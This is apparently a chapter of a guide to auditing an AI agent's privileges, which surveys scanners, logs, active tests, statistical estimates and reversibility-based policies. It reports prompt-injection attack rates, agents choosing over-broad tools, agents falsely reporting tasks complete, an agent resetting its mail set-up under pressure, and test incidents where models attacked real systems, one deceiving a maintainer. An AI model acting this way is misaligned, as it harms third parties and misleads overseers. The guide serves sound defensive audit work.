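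SkillScope's static step reads the skill without running it. It breaks the written instructions and the scripts into single actions, each with an operation and an object, such as "send" and "report". It joins the actions into one graph whose arrows show their order, the conditions on them, the flow of data, and where an instruction calls a script and gets a result back. A language model then uses each action's neighbours in the graph as context to check the action against the skill's declared purpose, and keeps any that might not fit.

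The dynamic step tests those candidates. SkillScope follows the graph to find chains of actions that reach a candidate, and a language model writes a realistic user request for each chain. An agent carries out each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the original skill and once with the candidate action removed or disabled. Language models judge whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

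In a test on 200 skills labelled by people, 100 of them over-privileged, SkillScope found 95 of the over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the others. With a language model judging each skill's text and code in place of the two runs, it found 82 and wrongly flagged 25. An auditor who only reads the text and code should expect errors on about that scale. The best of six existing scanners, MalSkills, found 86 and wrongly flagged 12, while the weakest, Nova-Proximity, found 14. The comparison with these scanners favours SkillScope because they were designed to look for malicious skills, not to judge whether an honest skill does too much for a particular request.

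Wu and colleagues then applied SkillScope to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. The static step found candidates in 8,328, and the dynamic step confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. They checked 300 of the confirmed skills by hand, and about 94% of those confirmations were correct.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the labelled test. If SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of harmless skills in the full set, as it did in the labelled test, it would have produced about 3,700 false alarms, more than half of everything it confirmed. The hand check implies fewer than 400. The harmless skills in the labelled test may have been unusually difficult, because the researchers chose the sample to cover many kinds of operation. The people who checked the flags may also have agreed with them too readily. The true share is probably still near a tenth, but it is less certain than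 a figure of 6,590 suggests.

Knowing the source of excess privilege is as useful to an auditor as knowing its extent. The written instructions alone caused the excess in 5,092 of the 6,590 skills (77%), so an auditor who read only the scripts would have missed it. If an operator has explicitly approved an over-privileged skill, the inventory should still record that decision.

### What a scan of the code leaves open

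Nian and colleagues used a static analysis program called Agent Audit to look for weaknesses in six well-known open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted input from the model without checking it, as the text-editing tool did with its file path.

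The number is easy to overinterpret, since only 134 of the findings fell into the program's highest confidence tier. The researchers call their evidence a proxy that cannot certify how any system will behave. They also wrote the program themselves and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the result. The choice of projects also matters. Neither Generative Agents, which simulates the inhabitants of a small town, nor MLAgentBench, a benchmark, resembles an agent with access to a firm's accounts.

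A static scan also has limits that better rules would not remove. The scan can show that a function for sending email has no approval step, but the host may add one before calling the function. If the code reads its permissions from a setting, the scan can't find the value, which exists only on the operator's machine. Some programs download their tool definitions when they start, so the code an auditor reads is incomplete. As Nian and colleagues point out, a finding also does not prove that anything will go wrong in use. Testing the running agent can settle some of these points. For the inventory, the auditor should at least check each finding against the deployed configuration before recording a route as open.

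### How far to trust a scanner

An auditor with hundreds of tools to examine will want to scan them with a program first, but existing scanners did poorly in their largest test. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 different MCP servers and used AI agents to repair and start them, which got more than 37,000 running for testing. Scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were true. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

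A server can have many alerts and is vulnerable if even one is true, so half the servers aren't necessarily safe. But a warning that applies to 97% of servers barely helps an auditor decide which to read first.

Scanners for skills have similar problems. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner detected 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. At those rates, if one skill in 100 were malicious, only about one in 60 flagged skills would be malicious. Another of the scanners, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, gave harmless skills an average of 11.7 alerts and malicious ones 6.3, so the number of alerts doesn't show how dangerous a skill is either.

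Running several scanners and counting votes does not solve the problem, because scanners often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of the same agent's skill registry, at least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, only 468 were flagged by all three, and 82% were flagged by only one.

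The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, flagged 73% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. SkillSpector gave warnings for 75% of the skills that the registry judged merely suspicious. An auditor who counted only the skills that both scanners flagged would miss most of what each is good at finding.

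The causes of the false alarms are more useful to an auditor than the rates. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), one Cisco product judges tools by their descriptions and labels powerful but legitimate ones unsafe, and another scanner treats ordinary file access as a sign of compromise. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, 28 of 34 critical findings came from three rules that match any package which both reads a setting and uses the network. Most skills with a critical finding openly declared a setting that looks like a credential, and the maintainers recognise this pattern as a skill reading its own key to call its own service.

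Many of these false alarms about vulnerabilities still correctly identify a capability. A tool that can read every file belongs in the inventory even if its code is flawless. An auditor can therefore note the effect an alert identifies, ignore the severity rating, and look for the effect in the code. The absence of an alert is much less useful. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), mcp-scan detected only four of 120 deliberately malicious servers. That test is more than a year old and newer versions may do better, but no result here justifies skipping a powerful tool's code because a scanner raised no alert.

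### Whether an agent can audit itself

An operator might ask the agent what it can do, since it already has access to its own environment. *I Audited My Own Agent Environment. Here's What I Found*, a post from April 2026, illustrates what the answer could look like. It was published under the name Alex Reed, who claims to be an AI agent running on OpenClaw. Neither that claim nor the findings have been independently confirmed, so the post is not evidence about agents in general.

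Reed lists three keys with more access than the work required, no limits on outgoing connections, and passwords in plain text files. The browser tool could open the user's own logged-in profile, which Reed had never done. Background programs could outlive the session that started them. The records of Reed's actions were in a folder that Reed could edit. That counts as no protection, the lowest level on the scale Nian and colleagues use for the integrity of records. The higher levels, in ascending order, are append-only, cryptographically linked and signed entries.

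Some of the remedies were real, such as withdrawing write access from a search key, but others were only promises. Reed resolved not to follow arbitrary links, download programs or run untrusted code. Nothing enforces these rules, and Reed concedes that they are the worrying ones. Reed also began a new action log, but it is as editable as the old one. The passwords moved to another folder, still in plain text, and the post includes the folder's name.

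The case for self-audit is that it takes little effort and the agent works through the same account, files and network as it does in ordinary use. It may therefore find a forgotten token that no design document mentions, and it can repeat the audit every week. Reed's list covers most of what an outside auditor would check, and includes a capability that no log of past actions would have shown.

But the agent's answer is generated by a model and can be wrong. Reed writes in one sentence that the SourceHut key works with reduced permissions and that SourceHut offers only all-or-nothing access. These can't both be true, and only SourceHut could settle which is. Reed also says all three keys need only read access, although one of them publishes web pages. An attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's memory could make it leave items off the list. Searching for credentials also requires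 the agent to act, and it leaves a list of secrets where the agent, and anyone who controls it, can read them.

Having a model check its own list may add little. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent examined the code of MCP servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model, told to remove obvious hallucinations, kept just over 15,000. A third agent, using a different model, kept 438 (19%) of a random sample of 2,287. The second agent had an easier task and the third may have been too strict, so sharing a model does not explain the whole difference. But the difference is large enough that a model's approval of its own findings is weak evidence.

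Whether these objections matter depends on how the operator uses the agent's answer. A self-audit can add entries to the inventory but should never be used to remove one or close a question. If the agent reports that it can reach a bank session and the auditor confirms this, the new entry is valid even if the agent is unreliable. But the auditor learns almost nothing if the agent doesn't mention a bank session. The auditor should check each reported item with the operating system or the credential's issuer, and keep the finished inventory where the agent cannot read or change it.

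## Observing and testing the agent while it runs

An inventory compiled from configuration, code and credentials lists routes that nobody has tried. Some may be closed in practice, for example because a server rejects the call. The inventory also omits routes the auditor did not think of. The auditor can correct both kinds of error by reading the records of past runs and giving the agent test tasks. A run is one task from start to finish, such as processing one invoice.

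### What logs add to the inventory

The invoice agent leaves records in several places. The host logs each tool call with its arguments and result, and the policy engine logs which rule matched, if any. The accounts provider keeps a history of changes to suppliers and payments. The firewall logs the outside addresses that the agent's machine contacted.

A year's log of tool calls is too long to compare with an inventory line by line, so the auditor first sorts the calls into action types, such as "look up a supplier" or "send a message to an address outside the firm". Sorting by tool name alone is too coarse because the agent can use the same tool for different action types, such as reading a file as text and reading it with the optional argument that returns a public web address.

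If the log contains an action type that is missing from the inventory, the operator adds it. The evidence for the new entry is strong because the effect has already happened. A logged call that ran without matching any rule confirms that the default is permissive in practice. The log also shows how heavily the agent depends on each tool, and the operator can later test a new policy on the same records. An effect stays in the inventory even if it never appears in the log.

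Logs also miss some effects of what the agent has already done. The host logs a shell command, but if that command starts a script, the script may change a hundred files without adding another line to the log. If the agent saves a file in the folder that the nightly payment program reads, the host logs the saved file, but the resulting payment appears only in the bank's records. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) intercepts the requests that tool servers send to outside services and records them separately. An auditor who has both records can look for outside requests that no logged tool call explains.

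The agent's own messages are a poor substitute for either record. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes several cases in which agents reported a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted the report. The auditor should therefore count an effect as observed only if the change appears in the system the agent was meant to change.

Sometimes an action is missing from a log for a temporary reason. In the same study, scheduled tasks often failed to run until the researchers upgraded the agents' software on 10 February 2026. An auditor who read only earlier logs might have concluded that the agents could not act on a schedule.

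### Four kinds of active test

In an active test, the auditor creates a situation where the agent has a reason to use a particular capability and records what the agent does.

A stand-in tool has the same name, description and input format as a real tool, but it only records the call and returns a plausible result. The auditor can replace the tool for changing bank details with a stand-in, plant a message that announces a new account, and see whether the model requests the change, without putting any supplier's record at risk. The stand-in belongs behind the policy engine, where the real tool would be, so that the test covers the policy as well as the model.

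A synthetic account is a real account that the auditor creates for the test, such as an invented supplier in the accounts system or a mailbox that no employee uses. The agent acts on it through the real tool server with a real credential. The auditor can then learn things that a stand-in can't show, such as whether the accounts provider requires a second confirmation before it accepts a new payee.

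Decoy data is a file or record with no business use that contains a marker, usually a long random string that exists nowhere else. The auditor puts the decoy where the agent can read it, then searches outgoing mail, web requests and public links for the marker.

The auditor can also set a task that needs a capability the policy does not name. For example, the auditor could ask the invoice agent to copy all future mail from one supplier to the purchasing department. The obvious tool for this creates forwarding rules, and the policy does not list it. If the agent instead writes a shell script that forwards the mail, the auditor has found another way for the agent to forward mail.

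| Test | What a positive result proves | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in tool | The model requests this call in this situation, and the policy lets it through | Another task, wording or attempt might produce the request |
| Synthetic account | The whole route works today, including the credential | The agent's everyday credential may have wider rights, or the failure may be temporary |
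| Decoy data | Data from the marked place reached the place where the auditor found it | The data may have left in altered form, or by an exit nobody watched |
| Task needing an unnamed capability | The default lets this call run without approval | The default is untested if the model never requested the call |

A positive test result can be incomplete evidence. When the agent calls a stand-in for a tool, the auditor still doesn't know whether the real tool would have accepted the call. A marker in the data that turns up outside the firm shows that the data left, but another program may have sent it, so the auditor has to find the transfer in the logs.

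A negative result can mean that the policy refused the call or that the model never requested it. A refusal is good evidence about the policy. If the model made no request, the auditor can bypass the model and send the host a prepared request. The host treats the request as if it came from the model, and the policy engine allows it, refuses it or prompts for approval. This test takes seconds and should give the same result every time, unless the policy relies on a classifier.

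Tests of the model itself need to be repeated because its output varies. If a model makes a certain request in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will miss it, and it takes about 60 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

### Attacks through real tools

GrantBox, the test system that Zhang and colleagues built, connects agents to 10 real MCP servers with 122 tools that need sensitive privileges. The servers manage cloud infrastructure, databases, email, notes and files, among other things. They run in a container, an isolated software environment that the researchers can reset after a harmful run.

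A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious instructions, each with a plausible reason. The malicious instructions covered five kinds of harm, including sending data out, destroying data and disrupting infrastructure. The researchers paired each ordinary request separately with five randomly chosen malicious instructions, which made 500 cases for each model in each of two modes.

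In the first mode, the model chose each step after receiving the result of the previous one. Attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases on average across GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3. In the second mode, the model wrote a complete plan before starting, and the average was 79.05%. Planning helped Gemini 3 Flash most, cutting the attack success rate from 94.6% to 74.6%, while attacks on DeepSeek-v3 succeeded slightly more often with a plan.

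These percentages would not carry over to another agent. The models had no added defences, and the 500 cases reuse the same 50 instructions, so the averages are less precise than they would be with 500 independent cases. Such rates also depend heavily on the model and the attack. Anthropic's figure for its newest models, in a different prompt-injection test, is 0.09%.

The design is more useful to an auditor than the averages. Firms can build a similar environment, though Zhang and colleagues note that setting up the outside services and their data still takes effort.

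### Choosing a broader tool than the task needs

Agents also use more access than they need even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's choice of tool over-privileged when a less privileged tool that it has not yet ruled out would suffice for the task. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar makes an over-privileged choice if it uses a tool that can also read email and files before ruling out one that reads only the calendar.

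The researchers gave eleven models 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario had three tools with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call succeeded, while the higher-privilege tools worked on the first call. The model had up to five turns. A scenario counted against it if it used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all three lower-privilege ones.

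Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

About nine in ten of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices followed a failure. It chose a higher-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 more after trying two. The study has no separate set of runs without errors, but every first choice came before any error. In the scenarios where two tools had failed, a second attempt with either of those tools would have worked.

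Most models were more likely to choose tools that took administrator rights or skipped checks than tools that affected more people or records than necessary. Qwen3.5-397B, for instance, used tools that skipped checks in 45.7% of the relevant scenarios, but overly broad tools in only 13.1%. An auditor with little time should test the override and administrator tools first.

After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Prompt instructions to prefer narrow tools and retry before escalating reduced these choices in three other Qwen models, but less so once tools began to fail.

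An auditor can easily copy this design for a deployed agent. The auditor makes the stand-in for a narrow tool fail once with an ordinary error and records what the agent does next. If looking up a supplier fails, the invoice agent may try again, or it may use the shell to read the accounts server's token and query the database directly. Months of logs may contain no example of this because the accounts server has never been down.

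In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice without tool failures. They wrote 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and file management, and sorted them into five privilege levels, which were hidden from the models. In the first task, a model read short descriptions of 20 skills and named the one that fitted a request. In the second, it received the right skill's full instructions and the complete list of tools, and named the tools it would use.

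Ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the 600 requests in the first task and 45.2% to 66.6% of the 1,543 requests in the second. In the first task, they failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of clear requests, but on 75.3% to 87.3% of those whose wording implied a wider scope than necessary. In the second, they failed on at least 75% of requests for which a broader tool was more convenient.

The second task probably overstates the problem. Empty or unreadable answers count as failures, and they account for 22.8 points of GPT-5.4's 66.6% failure rate. An answer also counts as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference set, even a harmless read-only one. And choosing a broad skill may be reasonable when the request itself seems broad. The models named skills and tools but did not use them, so FORTIS measures what they would select, not what they would do with it.

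Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over-privileged choices in about 3% of the scenarios that Yang and colleagues used, judging by its results for each type of risk. In FORTIS, it failed on 40.3% of skill choices and 56.8% of tool choices. Both figures depend on how the tools overlap and how users phrase their requests, as well as on the model. An operator who wants to know how often an agent overreaches therefore has to test it with its own tools and typical requests.

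### Two weeks of live use

Of these studies, *Agents of Chaos* is the closest to an ordinary deployment. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine with persistent memory, email, a chat service, files and a shell. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers worked with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

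The researchers report at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands on their own machines. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

In one case, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, and later to delete an email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email. Under repeated pressure, and after twice asking that person to confirm, it reset its whole local email set-up and lost access to its mail. It did not reliably check whether the secret was gone. An inventory of declared tools would have shown that the agent could not delete an email, but not that it could do much more damage through the shell.

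The study cannot show how often these failures happen, and Shapira and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They wanted to establish that such failures exist, for which one example is enough. They also made failures more likely by giving the agents unrestricted shells, in some cases with administrator rights, and letting them edit their own operating instructions. Strangers could write to the agents directly, contrary to OpenClaw's security advice. The findings apply most strongly to agents with a similar set-up.

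The study gives auditors a reason to invite people who had no part in designing the agent to use it for a few days. A written test can only cover situations its author thought of, and people who improvise will find others. The auditor then adds each new effect they produce to the inventory.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

After reading the logs, an auditor can estimate how many new action types to expect in the next run. Suppose the invoice agent has completed 2,000 runs, and six action types each occurred in exactly one run.

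Let T be the number of runs, and let pᵢ be the probability that action type i occurs in any one run. Assume that pᵢ stays the same and that runs do not influence each other. Type i is new in the next run if it was absent from all T earlier runs and then occurs, which has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^T. The expected number of new types is the sum over all types:

Expected new types in the next run = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^T

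Nobody knows the individual probabilities, but the auditor can count Q1, the number of types that occurred in exactly one run. There are T runs in which that single occurrence could fall, and the type must be absent from the other T − 1:

Expected Q1 = Σ T × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(T − 1)

The second sum divided by T is the same as the first, except that its exponent is T − 1 instead of T, which makes Q1/T a very slight overestimate. The same estimate follows from imagining that any one of the 2,000 runs came last. That run would have added one new type for each type that occurs in it alone, and the average of this number over all the runs is Q1/T.

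For the invoice agent, Q1/T is 6/2,000, or 0.003. The firm should expect about one new action type per 333 runs at first, and fewer later as fewer unseen types remain.

This is a version of the Good–Turing estimator. The original estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new type, where each observation belongs to exactly one type, as an animal belongs to one species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing, with test inputs as the animals and program behaviours as the species. It also gives a formula for inputs that show several behaviours, as an agent's runs do. For a single further run, that formula reduces to almost exactly Q1/T.

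Six is a small number to base an estimate on. If rare types turn up independently, a count of six is consistent with a true average of about two to 13, so the expected number of new types per run could be between 0.001 and 0.007. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) warns that such estimates are unreliable in small samples, because a few chance occurrences can change the count substantially. A count of zero is especially misleading, since the formula then predicts that nothing new will ever happen.

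Q1/T covers new types of every kind. Often the auditor is more concerned about one particular effect, such as a forwarding rule that copies mail to an outsider, which has never occurred in 2,000 runs. If its rate is p per run, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the log at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

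Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives this derivation. With 2,000 runs, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.0015. At that rate, the agent would create about 15 such forwarding rules in its next 10,000 runs, even though the log contains none so far.

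The bound applies to one effect that the auditor chose in advance. A bound that covers several unseen effects at once has to be wider. According to Painsky, the simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of effects. For five effects, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.6/n, or 23 occurrences in 10,000 runs.

### When the estimates fail

Both calculations assume the runs are independent. Suppose invoices arrive in batches of 20 and the agent handles every invoice in a batch nearly the same way. The 2,000 runs then contain about as much information as 100 independent runs, and the bound for an unseen effect is 3/100, which allows up to 300 occurrences in 10,000 runs instead of 15. Q1 is also too low, because a rare action that occurs in one run of a batch tends to occur in the others. The auditor can reduce this error by counting batches instead of runs. Memory also makes runs dependent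 if an instruction the agent saved in one run affects later ones.

The probabilities also have to stay the same. A new model, tool or prompt can change them all, so the count should restart from zero after any of these changes.

The third assumption is that future inputs resemble past ones, which fails when somebody chooses them. Böhme's experiments include a mild example, in which a testing program adapts its inputs to what it has already found. Ten minutes into a session, the estimator predicted that the program would have reached 71.7% of the tested code five minutes later. It had reached 83.3%, though most of the other forecasts were close. A fraudster can cause a much larger error, because an effect that ordinary mail triggers once in 10,000 runs may occur nearly every time if the fraudster has found the message that causes it. Active tests also use chosen inputs, so the auditor should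 not count them as ordinary runs.

A harmful action can also belong to a familiar type. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if testing has exposed no error, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. The bound holds there because a first error is always a new species. But an agent's payment to a fraudster is the same type of action as its payment to a supplier, so the firm could have a very low estimate for new action types and still lose money through a familiar one.

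### Whether the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it treats a task as a test. It might avoid a forbidden tool for that reason, and a clean result would then reveal little about ordinary use. It might also take risks because the situation doesn't seem real, so an alarming result may exaggerate the danger.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber security tests. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target, and the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and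 its testing partner, Irregular, had left it connected to the internet.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic considers this pattern consistent with newer models responding better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

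An auditor can make a test harder for the agent to recognise by copying real tasks with as few changes as possible and using the agent's ordinary prompt. Stand-ins should return results in the usual format, including occasional ordinary errors. If the host records the model's reasoning, the auditor should search it for remarks about tests or simulations. Finding none does not prove that the model failed to recognise the test.

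### When a test reaches real systems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a similar case in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, it ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

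AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so this was not an escape. Some runs also had a faulty task description, which led the agent to believe wrongly that the challenge was impossible within its limits. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because some agents acted the same way in runs with correct instructions. It cannot yet determine when the agents' actions reflected an understanding that the targets were real.

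Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. Nor do the conditions resemble those of an invoice agent, which has no instruction to attack anything. The incidents are still relevant to an ordinary audit because the failures in the test set-up were simple ones that any auditor could repeat. Several safeguards follow from the two disclosures:

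- Block the network from outside the agent's machine, allow only the addresses the test needs, and confirm before the first run that the block works. Anthropic's prompt ruled out internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the connection was open.
- Use accounts and credentials that exist only for the test, and withdraw them afterwards.
- Choose invented names that cannot belong to anyone. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" for this purpose.
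- Make sure the agent can complete the task by the intended route.
- Watch the run as it happens, with the power to stop it. AISI's general security monitoring found the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.
- Restore the environment after every run, and remove anything the agent left elsewhere, so that one run cannot influence the next.
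- State in the task which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks this alone would probably have kept its models off the internet.

The last safeguard can make a test easier to recognise. The auditor can avoid this by including limits that suit the job, such as "contact only suppliers on the approved list", in both the agent's everyday prompt and its test prompts. The network block must work whether or not the model follows these limits. AISI writes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

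The firm can answer most of the open questions about the invoice agent with prepared requests and stand-in tools, without using a real account. It needs synthetic accounts only for questions about an outside service, such as whether the accounts provider accepts a new payee without confirmation. It should ask the provider for a test environment first, because a mistake in the live system could pay a real person.

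## Turning audit findings into a new policy

Seven of the 15 effects in the invoice agent's inventory have no policy decision. Four belong to the unlisted tools, and the other three are hidden behind tools that the policy allows. The firm takes each effect through the same steps:

1. Decide whether the agent needs the capability.
2. If it does not, remove the capability at its source.
3. If it does, classify the effect by how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo it.
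4. Write a rule that covers only the calls the work requires, and record who owns the rule and why it exists.
5. Change the default for everything that still has no rule.
6. Replay the new policy over recorded calls, then enforce it in stages.

### Removing what the agent does not need

Someone who knows the work has to decide which tools the agent needs, because the log only shows which tools it has used. The invoice agent has not created a forwarding rule in 2,000 runs, but perhaps no task has called for one yet. If the clerk explains that staff always set up their own forwarding rules, the agent doesn't need the tool.

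Revoking a credential's permission blocks every route that uses the credential, while a "deny" rule blocks only the route it names. The firm already denies the tool for deleting files, for example, but the agent may still be able to delete them through the shell. If the firm revokes the email token's right to change mailbox settings, neither the email tool nor a shell script with the same token can create a forwarding rule. Disconnecting the tool alone would leave the token's permissions unchanged. The agent also has no reason to add payees, so the firm revokes that right at the accounts provider.

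If other programs share the agent's token, revoking a right could break them, so the firm should first give the agent its own credential. Some services bundle many rights into one permission, so the firm cannot withdraw one without losing the rest. It then has to settle for a "deny" rule and should record in the inventory which other routes remain open.

### Writing a narrow rule

A rule for a whole tool often allows more than the work requires, so the rule should also check the arguments. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives the example of an agent that may process refunds only below $500. Its rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language. A similar rule for the invoice agent could let it save files in one folder:

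```
permit(principal, action == Action::"save_file", resource)
when { context.input.folder == "invoice-archive" };
```

The rule matches only if the folder argument is exactly "invoice-archive". Some tools take a full file path instead. If a rule checks only how the path begins, the agent can use ".." later in the path to leave the folder, and the rule will still match.

This tool overwrites any existing file of the same name, and the policy engine can't determine from the call's arguments whether one exists. The firm can turn on version history for the folder to keep the earlier version of an overwritten invoice.

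Each rule needs an owner and a written reason, such as "head of accounts; the agent files processed invoices here". The owner should be the person responsible for the work, because they can judge whether an exception makes sense. The reason helps the next auditor tell a deliberate decision from a rule someone added to stop the prompts.

### Classifying actions by whether anyone can undo them

Some mistakes are easy to reverse and others are permanent. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five Reversibility Classes for agents' actions:

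| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask each time |
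| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act alone |

R1 requires that somebody has a full record of the earlier state, that the agent can already write that state back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Deliberately sending content to an outsider is therefore R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

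If a call has several effects, the hardest one to undo determines its class. A rule can lower the class for particular arguments, but it should match only a narrowly defined safe form. A database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, may still be unsafe because it can call functions that change data. An operator can also bring some actions down to R1 by saving the state before each call. If the save fails, the original class applies.

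An unknown tool counts as R4 unless the operator trusts its annotations. The accompanying program asks for approval for classes R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the host's own rules, so unknown tools require approval by default.

The scheme comes with a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with 62% labeled R0 and 21% labeled R4. Waghmare and Sufi also translated the tools' MCP annotations into classes and could compare these with the registry's labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, or 24.5%. The annotations gave the stricter class for 85 of these and the more lenient one for 33. Some of the differences come from the translation, which never produces R2 and treats every tool that both changes something and deals with outside entities as irreversible.

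The differences between the annotations and the registry matter most when they affect whether a call needs approval, as they did for 61 tools. Of these, 41 would need approval only under the annotations and 20 only under the registry. Ten of the 20 are annotated as read-only but listed as irreversible in the registry.

This comparison does not establish which label is right, because the registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. Sufi was the only reviewer and rated 148 tools, approving AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of them. Only 75 of the 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry exactly, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. The disagreement rate may be lower across the whole registry, because the sample included every tool labelled R1 or R2, and those are probably the hardest to judge. But the registry labelled 31 of the sampled tools R1, while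 the review gave only two tools that label. An operator should be especially wary of R1 labels, since they let the agent act first and notify later.

### What the replay of 2,158 runs found

A replay applies a policy to recorded tool calls to see which ones it would have allowed, held for approval or refused. Waghmare and Sufi replayed several policies over 2,158 runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks. Of these, 1,209 were ordinary and 949 contained a prompt-injection attack. Their main policy also depends on the agent's earlier actions. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data out becomes R4 unless the operator has approved the destination.

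The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular call.

| Policy | Attack calls held, of 29 | Approval requests in ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs without a request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Distinguish reading from writing | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility Classes with memory | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
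| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The main policy caught 11 attacks that the read/write rule missed, all because it treats a web visit as a way to send data out. Without that assumption, the policy does no better than the simple rule, with nearly the same number of approval requests. The replay is therefore stronger evidence for watching for data leaving through web visits than for the five classes. The policy caught all 29 attacks, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could still be about 10%. The policy would also interrupt most ordinary work, since only 119 of the 770 successful ordinary runs would have finished without an approval request.

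### Why reversibility does not replace severity

Waghmare and Sufi do not intend their classes to replace an assessment of severity, because even a compensable action may do serious harm first. For example, changing a supplier's bank details could count as R1 because the accounts provider keeps a history of changes, the agent can restore the old details, and no outsider acts on the new ones until the next payment. Under the suggested policy, the agent would change the details and then notify somebody, which helps only if that person reads the notice before the payment goes out.

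Sharing a file by link raises the opposite problem. The link works only for the firm's own staff, so it can do little harm, but it belongs in R3 because it changes who has access, and the firm would have to approve every link. Sending a supplier a two-line acknowledgement falls in R4.

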